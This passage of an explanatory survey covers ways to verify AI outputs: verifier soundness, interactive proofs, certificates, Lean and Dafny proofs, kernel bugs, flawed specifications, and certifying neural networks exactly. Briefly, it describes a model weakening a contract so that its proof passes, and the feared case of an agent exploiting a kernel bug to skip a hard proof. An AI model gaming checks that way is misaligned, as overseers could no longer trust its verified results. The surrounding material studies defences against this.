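This probability is over questions drawn from some typical set and over the random choices of the model and the verifier. If the verifiability is β, the model's answers are correct with probability at least β − s, because V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

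A verifier's soundness doesn't depend on which question is asked. A model that scores 90% on algebra tests may still get a student's question wrong, and the score doesn't show whether it has. A sound verifier will probably reject a wrong answer, even if the question is unlike anything in the tests. The model's average accuracy then determines only how often the student gets an answer that passes.

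The paper gives two training methods. In Transcript Learning, an honest prover produces many conversations that V accepts, and the model learns to reproduce the prover's side of them token by token. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that V accepts. RLVF needs no honest prover, but it can't start from a model whose proofs V never accepts, because there would be nothing to reinforce. A developer can therefore begin with Transcript Learning and continue with RLVF.

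*Self-proving LLM (contd.)* (Zhao and Kang, 2026), notes on a lecture by one of the paper's authors, gives a reason to train a model even when an honest prover already exists. The model can take less compute to run, because it only has to handle typical questions, while the honest prover has to handle the hardest ones too. For some problems, a developer can also choose the proof first and build a question to fit it, though the model may then learn quirks of how the questions were built.

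Amit and colleagues tested both methods on greatest common divisors. They trained small models, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The certificate was the same kind of pair as 1 and −1 for 212 and 159, so the verifier had no questions to ask and its soundness error s was zero. On 1,000 new pairs, the results were:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
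|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The paper's text gives 79.3% for RLVF instead of 78.3%. The last row comes from models that also learned to write out the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm before the proof. These models also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the training examples showed, so they did more than copy the steps. Each of these runs took about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, whereas the RLVF run took more than a month.

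Finding greatest common divisors doesn't require a neural network, and these methods need a separate verifier and trained model for each task. But the experiment shows that learning to prove an answer can be much harder than learning to give it. Amit and colleagues also count reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a widely used way of training language models, as an implementation of RLVF.

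### When a person does the checking

Two papers apply these ideas to AI safety and to human checkers. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes interactive proofs that are doubly efficient, meaning that the work stays manageable for both the honest prover and the verifier. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace the verifying program with a person, who can make mistakes.

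In one of their examples, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer checks one of its J requirements at random. If there is a conflict, the organizer finds it with probability at least 1/J. With 20 requirements and a single conflict, it would take 59 independent random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so checking all 20 in order would be quicker. Freivalds' test needs only five rounds to bring the chance of a miss down to at most 3.1%, because a single wrong entry shows up in half of all possible rounds.

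More checks also give a correct answer more chances to fail. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of a true claim passing is at least the product of the chances that each round goes right. If each round goes right 98% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed at least a 90% chance of passing five rounds, but only 30% for 59. They also compare checking a matrix product with five small random tests to multiplying the matrices out in one go. For the same total effort, only the small tests meet their targets for both accepting wrong products and rejecting correct ones. This result depends on assumed figures for how hard each task is for a person, and their simulations used language models instead of people.

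### When a short certificate exists

The best candidates are formulas that are hard to solve but easy to evaluate. Suppose a borrower repays a €1,000 loan in two yearly instalments of €576.19, and an AI system reports that the interest rate is 10%. Finding the rate generally takes trial and error, but the check takes one line:

576.19 / 1.10 + 576.19 / 1.10² = 1,000.00

The sum falls as the rate rises, so no other rate fits. A reader can therefore check the answer without a separate certificate.

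McConnell and colleagues prove that if both answers to a yes-or-no question always have a short certificate that a program can check quickly, the question belongs to a class called NP ∩ coNP. Many practical questions probably lie outside this class. For example, a delivery route of 95 km proves that a route under 100 km exists, but nobody knows a short certificate that works whenever no such route exists.

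A partial certificate can still be useful. In one small routing example from *Certifying Algorithms*, the best route costs 10, and linear programming proves that no route can cost less than 9. A user who receives that route can't be sure it is the best, but knows that its cost is at most 1 above the minimum.

McConnell and colleagues show that, in principle, any deterministic program that accepts every input can supply a certificate if someone has formally proved the program correct. The certificate consists of the program, the proof and a complete record of the run. The proof is needed because the record shows only what the program does with the input, not that the program computes the right thing. But the record is as long as the computation, so checking it saves no work, and McConnell and colleagues acknowledge that the construction isn't practical.

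Between these extremes, a certificate may exist but take longer to produce than the answer. In 2010, known algorithms could decide in time proportional to a network's size whether it stays connected after losing any two points, but the best known certifying algorithm took time proportional to the square of the number of points.

### What a failed check means

With a remainder check or Freivalds' test in exact arithmetic, a failure proves the answer wrong, because a correct answer always passes. When the check relies on a certificate, a failure may mean only that the certificate is wrong. Suppose a model correctly reports gcd(212, 159) = 53 but supplies 1 and 1 as the coefficients. The check fails because 212 × 1 + 159 × 1 is 371, not 53. The answer is then unconfirmed, and the user can ask for another certificate or compute the answer some other way. But if the reported number doesn't divide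 212, it is certainly wrong.

Most answers that fail a check can still be correct. After Transcript Learning alone, 39.7% of the model's answers failed the check, but only 1.2% of all its answers were wrong, so about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. With intermediate steps, about 65% of the rejected answers were correct.

A passed check also needs careful interpretation unless the soundness error is zero. Suppose a source gets 90 of 100 matrix products wrong, and the user runs one round of Freivalds' test on each. The 10 correct products pass, but about 45 wrong ones may pass too, so most of the accepted products could be wrong. Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If a producer can submit a wrong product ten times, with one new round each time, the chance that it passes at least once can be as high as 99.9%. Running twenty rounds per attempt solves both problems. Even after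 a thousand attempts, the chance that a wrong product has passed is below 0.1%.

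## Machine-checked proofs of programs and answers

A certificate or a remainder check confirms one answer at a time, but a formal proof can show that a program gives the right answer for every input it accepts. A firm can therefore verify its invoice program once instead of checking each total. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a language model can write it.

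Lean is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians and uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. A program for the invoice and a proof about it fit in three lines:

```
def total (a b c : Int) : Int := a + b - c

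theorem total_correct (a b c : Int) :
    total a b c = a + b - c := rfl
```

The amounts are in cents, and `Int` is the type of whole numbers of any size, positive or negative. The theorem is the specification that, for any three whole numbers, the program's output equals a + b − c. The proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity. Lean replaces `total a b c` with its definition and checks that both sides are the same expression.

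The proof is short because the specification repeats the program. Lean would reject it if one had a plus sign where the other had a minus sign. But a programmer who mistakes the discount for a charge will write a + b + c in both, and Lean will accept the proof.

### Contracts

A proof about A + B − C is more useful when the numbers have a limited size. In the language Dafny, programmers attach a contract to each piece of code. Preconditions, marked `requires`, limit the inputs, and postconditions, marked `ensures`, state what must be true of the output. This version uses 32-bit integers:

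```
newtype int32 = x: int | -0x8000_0000 <= x < 0x8000_0000

method Total(a: int32, b: int32, c: int32) returns (y: int32)
  requires 0 <= a <= 1_000_000_000
  requires 0 <= b <= 1_000_000_000
  requires 0 <= c <= 1_000_000_000 && c <= a + b
  ensures (y as int) == (a as int) + (b as int) - (c as int)
{
  y := a + b - c;
}
```

The limits are the invoice's permitted range in cents, so 10 million euros is written as a billion. The postcondition repeats the formula in integers of unlimited size, so Dafny has to prove that the 32-bit calculation gives the same result. It can do so because a + b is at most 2,000,000,000, which is below the type's maximum of 2,147,483,647, and subtracting the discount leaves a number between 0 and a + b. If someone raised the limit to 11 million euros, a + b could reach 2.2 billion, and Dafny would reject the program even though the program would still calculate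 nearly every real invoice correctly.

Contracts help most when the specification is much simpler than the program. For sorting, two lines are enough:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (t: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |t| ==> t[i] <= t[j]
  ensures multiset(t) == multiset(s)
```

These lines require exactly the same items in the right order, and they stay the same whether the program has ten lines or thousands tuned for speed. A reader who accepts these requirements and trusts the checker doesn't have to read the program.

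Business rules are seldom this complete. The rule "Every worker gets at least the minimum wage for the hours worked" is much shorter than a payroll program, but a program that paid all workers exactly the minimum wage would satisfy it, even if some were owed more.

### What a proof checker trusts

Dafny uses an automatic solver to find its proofs, so its trusted base includes the solver and the software that translates code into the solver's input. Lean's trusted base is smaller. People and models usually write a Lean proof as a series of commands, such as `omega`, which solves problems in whole-number arithmetic. A part of Lean called the elaborator expands the commands into a complete proof, and the kernel, a much smaller program, checks the result. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the elaborator is untrusted by design. If a bug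 in the elaborator produces a bad proof, the kernel should reject it.

A Lean file can compile with part of a proof missing, because Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of the missing part and gives a warning. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, explains that if one lemma has such a gap, Lean also accepts any result that depends on it. The post adds that using the command `native_decide` means relying on the compiler to be correct. Readers can detect both by asking Lean to list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, behind a theorem, since ordinary mathematics needs at most three.

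The kernel can also have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it because it did not check the types of certain unused parameters. This bug meant the kernel could accept a proof of "false", from which any statement follows. Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the disproof, because the copy in use was a week old and had a different bug that its developers had since fixed.

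Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, criticized Lean for putting so much into its kernel, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. De Moura's account, published two days later, gives a partial answer, since nanoda caught all of the further kernel mistakes that an OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity had found. However, the system found them through a deliberate search, not through a proof that anyone had believed.

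By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, and users could run them all with one command. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche. Claude models wrote it and proved it consistent under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. "Consistent" means that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, so it can't accept a proof of "false" unless set theory contains a contradiction.

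The consistency proof doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program. To reduce the risk from bugs there, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers, so running both versions gives good protection. Con-leche still isn't fully independent of the official kernel, because that kernel checked its consistency proof.

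In November, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people who rushed to check the proof used con-leche. Within weeks, the Lean community announced that it had full confidence in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

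Some people worry that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug to avoid writing a difficult proof. Breitner calls this risk theoretical, having seen no agent try it unless asked.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel checks only the statement it receives. Lean's type `Nat` contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, but no negative numbers, and Lean defines 2 − 3 in this type as 0. The position of the brackets then changes the answer:

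(1 + 2) − 3 = 3 − 3 = 0

1 + (2 − 3) = 1 + 0 = 1

In ordinary arithmetic, both expressions are 0. Lean will prove both of these results, because they are correct under its definition of subtraction.

Suppose a programmer chooses `Nat` for the invoice because amounts are never negative, and writes the formula as A + (B − C). The total is right for the invoice with €349.95 for delivery and a €99.90 discount. But if delivery costs €50.00, B − C becomes 0, and the program returns €1,250.00 instead of €1,200.10. A theorem that the program computes a + (b − c) still has a valid proof, because the statement uses the same subtraction as the program.

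Stating the specification in a different form exposes the error. The total plus the discount should equal goods plus delivery, so the user can ask for a proof that total + c = a + b. With delivery at €50.00, the left side is 134,990 cents and the right side is 130,000. The equation fails for these amounts, so it cannot be proved in general.

People tend to discover that a formal statement is false when they can't prove it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The Lean code states that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n of at least 3. This is false because `Nat` includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the code as a statement, but its kernel will reject any attempted proof.

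An impossible precondition is more dangerous because it makes everything provable. Suppose one programmer adds `requires 0 <= c` to the contract, and another, who stores discounts as negative numbers, adds `requires c < 0`. No invoice meets both conditions, so the contract never applies, and Dafny will accept a program that always returns 7. A simple safeguard is a test that calls the program with a real invoice. Dafny rejects the call because a discount of 9,990 cents isn't below zero.

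A contract that can be met may still be too weak. If the postcondition says only that y is at most a + b, a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. A model that may edit both the contract and the program can therefore get a proof accepted by removing whatever is hard to prove from the contract, so it makes sense to finalize the contract before the model starts work.

Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, checks a model's proof against a theorem stated by the user. It also runs as a public web service. The user supplies a challenge file stating the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the model supplies a file with the proof. Comparator confirms that the two files state the same theorem, that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it. According to de Moura, the web service now also runs the nanoda checker by default. Comparator can't check whether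 the challenge expresses what the user meant.

A user can test whether a specification is too weak by introducing an error on purpose and seeing whether the check fails. Wu and colleagues did this with 624 small Lean theorems that check the numbers in AI systems' answers to 18 modelling problems. The theorems cover rules such as a correlation lying between −1 and 1, or a peak being at least as high as the average. They scaled decimals to whole numbers so that the checks didn't have to allow for rounding. In each of ten tests, they changed one number in an answer, and Lean rejected every altered version.

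The invoice total can be checked in the same way:

```
example : (125000 + 34995 - 9990 : Int) = 150005 := by decide
```

Lean has to redo the sum to check this line, so a formal proof of a single total is just a recomputation with a small trusted base.

### How well models write proofs

Small models still fail at long proofs with many numbers. Zhou and Li (2026), in *SCOPE*, explain why. If a proof contains k numbers that all have to be right, and the model gets each right with probability p, independently of the others, then the whole proof is right with probability at most

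p^k

For p = 0.9 and k = 15, this is about 21%. As a remedy, SCOPE has a tiny model choose the steps, an exact program do the arithmetic, and another program write the Lean text. The system proved 191 of 218 problems, while DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, an older model about 50 times larger, proved 18 by writing everything itself. The comparison favors SCOPE because its steps were designed for these types of problems, and it doesn't show how leading models would perform.

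During 2026, better systems progressed from single results to entire research papers. In January, a system called Aristotle wrote a Lean proof that solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, based on an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how the model solved one version of the problem, then extended its argument after participants in an online forum settled which version was intended. The proof needed no mathematical help from people beyond that clarification.

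By June, another system had outperformed Aristotle on longer work. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that translated the main results of two research papers into Lean without gaps, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines. Given the same papers, Aristotle left two gaps in one translation, at the hardest steps, and produced only a gap for the other. An earlier version of LeanMarathon left 26 gaps in its translation of the first paper. In that version, the agent that refined the plan had no access to the original proof, but the developers also changed other things between versions.

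In September, an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. As Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes, the theorem was the last of 100 on a list that had served as a benchmark for 20 years. The proof has 13 million lines, and compiling it took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

These theorems are about mathematics, but con-leche shows that models can also prove things about substantial programs. De Moura reports that con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads. Still, an expert supervised the work, and one success is little evidence of how often models succeed on ordinary business software.

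### OpenAI's papers of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal model, covering 372 problems. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

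None of the three had Lean code. This fits the idea that formal proofs prevent such errors, but it is weak statistical evidence because there was only one original error. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so an error in a random paper would probably have been in one of them anyway. The stronger argument is that Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the previous ones, and a step with the wrong sign usually doesn't. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning in the release that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

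Lean code doesn't always cover a paper's main claim. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counted about 38 (13%) for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. Xena's impression is that some formal proofs were unfinished when the company published the papers.

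For the rest, Lean shows that the theorem in the code is true, but someone still has to check that it matches the one in the paper. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed this. A month later, Xena wrote that nobody had systematically done the necessary tests, though it saw no reason to expect failures.

Checking that a theorem is stated correctly in Lean can take a lot of reading. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Xena reports that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that there is no known claim that anyone has checked the hardest ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a mistake in the definitions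 would probably have made the statement false and therefore impossible to prove. This doesn't rule out a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

A Lean proof can also establish exactly the right theorem while the written proof beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. The theorem is that

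p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong. At x = 0, the product is −1, but p(0) is 1. When someone asked a version of ChatGPT-6 to turn this argument into a Lean proof, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

The model revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, using the written proof only as a guide. If the written proof contains an error, the model has to find another argument to succeed. The Lean proof is then evidence for the theorem but not for the written proof.

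The paper's main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the written proof differs from the Lean proof, though they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, because it sums a different series. This doesn't affect the main theorem, since the functions involved can be differentiated any number of times, but someone who wants to use the m + 4 version elsewhere can't rely on Lean for it. Another lemma differs from its Lean version in both the bound and the argument.

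GPT-6 Astra Ultra found each of these differences in a little over three minutes, so models may help readers compare the two versions. But the question included the user's suspicion of a mistranslation, so the test doesn't measure how often the model would raise false alarms.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a limit on automatic translation. One of their examples has nearly the same form as the invoice formula. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest n for which

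x₁ + x₂ − n = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always solve the equation. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A Lean version can therefore set n to 0 and go on to prove facts about a number that doesn't exist. For equations with more variables, no algorithm can always tell whether a definition like this makes sense, even if it could solve the halting problem, the question of whether any given program ever stops.

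The theorem rules out a translator that handles every case, but not one that refuses doubtful cases. A translator could require a proof that n exists before using it. It would then never accept the empty definition, but it would also refuse some good definitions because it can't prove that n exists. This wouldn't help with other mistranslations, such as a lemma that needs an extra derivative.

Bastounis and colleagues give examples that support the claim that a Lean proof does not guarantee the written argument, which is weaker than their conclusion that it may offer no confidence in that argument. If a written proof guided a model to a similar Lean proof, lemma by lemma, it is probably more reliable than one that nobody has tried to formalize, and how much more depends on how closely the two proofs correspond. For OpenAI's ten earlier results, the model produced the arguments, people wrote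 them up with its help, and the model formalized them afterwards. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) therefore treats the connection between the manuscripts and the Lean code as essential to its assessment.

Many Lean users share the concern about translation. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements. He couldn't find one without a fatal error. Other AI systems had done most of the checking whether the translations were faithful. After OpenAI's October release, seven prominent Lean users warned in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that a rush to formalize all of mathematics could do lasting damage if done badly. They still favor a large,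 coordinated effort.

Xena's test for AI-generated Lean code has four questions: whether the formal statement matches the written one, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses, and whether a second kernel accepts it. None of these concerns the steps of the written proof. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or use one of its lemmas also has to check the text.

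The website Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Its *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. Two files also no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, so anyone who publishes a formal proof should record which version checked it.

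## Proving that a neural network computes exactly

A Lean proof about the invoice program covers code that people can read. Instead of such code, a neural network has units that each multiply their inputs by fixed numbers, called weights, and add up the results. But the network still performs a definite calculation, so the claim that it returns A + B − C is true or false, just as it would be for a program. If someone could prove that claim, the user wouldn't need an outside calculator.

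The proof is trivial for a single unit with weights 1, 1 and −1, because the unit computes 1 × A + 1 × B − 1 × C, which is the formula itself. Proofs become difficult when training has set millions of weights, or when the network processes numbers digit by digit, as language models do.

### Compiling a program into a network

One way around the difficulty is to start with a correct program and translate it into weights. Most language models are transformers, networks that alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and layers that process each position separately. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a programming language whose instructions match these layers. Some instructions apply the same operation at every position, such as tripling the number stored there. Others select certain positions and average their values.

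*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformers. The compiler finds the values each variable can take, converts instructions for single positions into lookup tables and select-and-average instructions into attention, and stacks the results in layers. One compiled program sorts a list by counting how many numbers are smaller than each number, which gives that number's place in the sorted list, and then moving it there.

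The translation isn't always exact. A RASP program either selects a position or doesn't, but attention in an ordinary transformer gives every position some weight. Tracr also approximates some numerical functions with straight-line segments. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) solves the attention problem by restricting the language so that it compiles exactly. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) instead adds loops, which let a program add numbers of any length, but its compiled networks match the programs only "up to the limits of numerical approximation". *Tracr-Injection* (2025) describes training an existing language model to imitate a compiled network, but this training doesn't guarantee an exact match either.

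### Extracting a program from a network

Translation can also go from network to program. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on 62 simple tasks and tried to recover each network's method as a Python program. The network for binary addition read two 10-bit numbers one pair of bits at a time and kept an internal state between steps. Its states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. Their software used these clusters to produce a short program that adds with a carry, as people do on paper.

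The researchers then translated this program into Dafny and proved that it adds any two 10-bit numbers correctly, except that it drops any carry out of the last bit. The proof covers only the extracted program, and the evidence that the network matches this program comes only from tests. The network had scored 100% on 65,536 examples, at most a sixteenth of the roughly one million possible pairs.

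The method recovered working programs for 32 of the 62 tasks. It failed on addition in bases 3 to 7, so it might well fail on decimal addition too. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies a related idea to current language models, using a language model to write programs that imitate individual attention heads, the units of an attention layer. Many of these programs can replace the heads without substantially changing the behavior of the model being studied. Such approximations help people understand a model, but an invoice total requires a program that matches the model exactly.

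### Proving a minimum accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved statements about trained networks directly. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by trying them all. The researchers then looked for shorter proofs based on how the networks work.

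| Proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Try sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use a fuller explanation of the network | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |

The middle proof relies on the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the longer combinations of them. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, checking every possible input would take about 2^70 times as much computing as training GPT-3 did. The shorter proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average, in under two minutes.

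Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanations they rely on leave small parts of the network unexplained, and the proof must assume that the errors from those parts add up in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts at once, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations of networks, because a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound.

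A minimum accuracy is also the wrong kind of guarantee for an invoice because, like a test score, it doesn't show which answers to trust. Even the exhaustive proof shows that the average network gets about one sequence in 1,250 wrong.

### Sketchpad's three-cell view

Mohsenvand gets an exact result for numbers of any length by limiting what the network reads. Sketchpad uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that reads images and text, with extra weights trained for arithmetic. The numbers are on a sheet, a grid that serves as the model's memory. At each step, the runtime shows the model a picture of three cells from the sheet and names the operation.

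For addition, the three cells are one column: the carry, the top digit and the bottom digit. The model returns the column's sum, the runtime writes down the digit and the carry, and the view moves one column to the left. For 4,999.98 + 0.02, written in cents, the steps are:

| Column | Carry | Top digit | Bottom digit | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | blank | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Next four, one at a time | 1 | 9 | blank | 10 each time |
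| First | 1 | 4 | blank | 5 |
| Beyond the first | blank | blank | blank | halt |

The result is 500,000 cents. The model receives the same input four times in this sum, and would receive it a thousand times in a sum with a thousand nines. That input contains nothing about the rest of the number, so the model's answer can't depend on the number's length.

The carry is blank or 1, and each digit is blank or 0 to 9, so addition has only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. Subtraction has another 242, so 484 views cover A + B − C. With multiplication, division, square roots and greatest common divisors, the total is 2,446. The model passed all of them in three and a half minutes, running in a web browser on a laptop.

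The theorem, proved in Lean, is that if the model answers correctly on every view the runtime can show it, then every run is correct, whatever its length. The proof is by induction on the steps. If the sheet is correct so far, the runtime shows the model the same view as in a correct run, so the model answers correctly and the sheet is still correct after the step.

Checking the list of views is also more thorough than testing sums. Nine sums with up to 1,024 digits reached only 202 of the 242 addition views, so those tests would have missed an error in any of the other 40.

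The certificate doesn't require anyone to understand how the model adds. Mohsenvand studied that separately by shifting the model's internal activity towards a different answer. The shift produced that answer in 79 of 80 addition steps when made after layer 20 of 24, but never when made at any point up to layer 15.

### Why earlier steps break the guarantee

If each step can read all the previous ones, as when a model writes out its working, there are infinitely many possible inputs. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests can certify such a model by constructing a network that passes the tests but fails on another input.

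The network should keep repeating one answer. At each step, the right answer starts with a lead of R over a wrong one, but an attention head reduces this lead by an amount that grows as the text gets longer. With one choice of weights, the reduction is 24/25 of R at the fourth step and 28/27 of R at the fifth, so the network is right four times and then wrong. Other weights delay the failure until step 1,001, or until just after any number of tests.

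If the same network reads only the current step, its input always has the same length. With the weights that failed at the fifth step, the push then stays at 12/19 of R, and the network is never wrong.

### The margin of 3.02

The certificate must also allow for hardware rounding. Sketchpad takes the token with the highest score, and the margin is the correct token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens. The smallest margin among the 2,446 views is 3.02, for 5 + 6 without a carry.

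Suppose different conditions change every score by less than 1.51. In the worst case, the right token's score falls by almost 1.51 and another token's score rises by almost as much. The right token's lead shrinks by less than 3.02, so it still has the highest score.

In Mohsenvand's tests, processing several views together changed scores by up to 1.09. This is within the limit, but the tests covered only a sample of the possible combinations. In an earlier version of the model, compressing the weights to 4 bits changed some margins from +9.4 to −8.9, making those answers wrong.

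The certificate therefore applies to particular model files on a particular device. On a different graphics processor, the software by default rechecks only the 10% of views with the smallest margins. The full guarantee requires rechecking all of them.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers the model's answers to the views, but the runtime also has to put the digits in the right columns, move the view correctly and stop at the right time. If it placed the delivery charge one column too far to the left, the model would add 125,000 and 349,950 and get every column right, but the result would be €4,749.50 instead of €1,599.95.

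The runtime blocks any view that isn't in the tables from reaching the model, and Mohsenvand tested a reference implementation on 1,000 random problems per procedure. However, the Lean proof assumes that the layouts and pencil-and-paper procedures are correct.

The certificate doesn't cover transcription errors either, such as a misread delivery charge. Sketchpad's conversation version, which uses the dialogue adapter, also has to decide when to use the sheet. It used the sheet in 98.9% of the test cases that called for it. In the rest, the certificate didn't apply because the certified procedure never ran.

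### Networks written from a specification

In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) certified whole networks instead of single steps. A language model reads a specification in plain language and writes a Python program that sets every weight of a small network, without using training examples. The 15 networks in their main set include ones for 8-bit arithmetic, the day of the week and the Luhn checksum, which catches typing errors in card numbers.

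If a network has few possible inputs, testing every one can prove that it computes exactly on the computer used. The same network might still fail on another computer, because different hardware may add numbers in different orders, which can change floating-point results.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a condition under which a network's additions need no rounding. The 32-bit floating-point format can store every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, exactly. Suppose all the terms that a unit adds are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to at most 2^24. Then every partial sum, in any order, is a whole number within that limit, so no addition needs rounding. If this holds for every unit and every input, the network gives the same results on any hardware that follows the standard rules for the format. Checking the output for every input once then proves that the network is correct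 on all such hardware. The argument also works for short binary fractions, such as quarters, if they are counted in units of the smallest fraction.

In cents, the invoice's three amounts add up to 125,000 + 34,995 + 9,990 = 169,985, far below the limit of 2^24 = 16,777,216. The single unit for A + B − C is exact for all invoices whose three amounts add up to at most €167,772.16. Above that, a cent can disappear. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216 in this format.

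Twelve of the 15 networks were certified as exact. One of the 12 needed a correction first, because the model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, which made every date one day off. Of the other three, a tax network stayed within $1.90 of the correct tax, and two had tasks with no exact answer, such as detecting motion in noisy images.

Some of the proofs cover far more inputs than a computer could try. There are 10^16 possible 16-digit card numbers, but the Luhn network adds up one contribution per digit, and many numbers lead to the same running totals. Tracking the totals digit by digit leaves only 145 cases at the end, and the check takes a tenth of a second.

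Certificates also caught errors that tests missed. When the researchers changed single weights in the networks, 567 of the changes broke exactness. The certificates detected all 567, but testing on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of them (7.4%).

### Limits and settings

A certificate can also show where a network stops working. The shortest-path network finds how far each point in a map of connected points is from the start. It stores 4,096 minus the distance, and this value can't go below zero, so any distance above 4,096 comes out as 4,096. On a chain where each link has length 5, the first wrong answer is at the 820th link, where the distance is 4,100. The researchers predicted this error before they tested for it. The network had passed every earlier test, on maps of up to 200 points.

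The network produces no warning when it reaches the limit, so the software around it should flag any answer of exactly 4,096. Other networks need their inputs checked. The day-of-week network, for example, returns a weekday even for a date that doesn't exist.

The exactness guarantee also depends on hardware and software settings. These settings void it:

- 16-bit arithmetic, or TF32, a less precise format that some graphics processors use for speed
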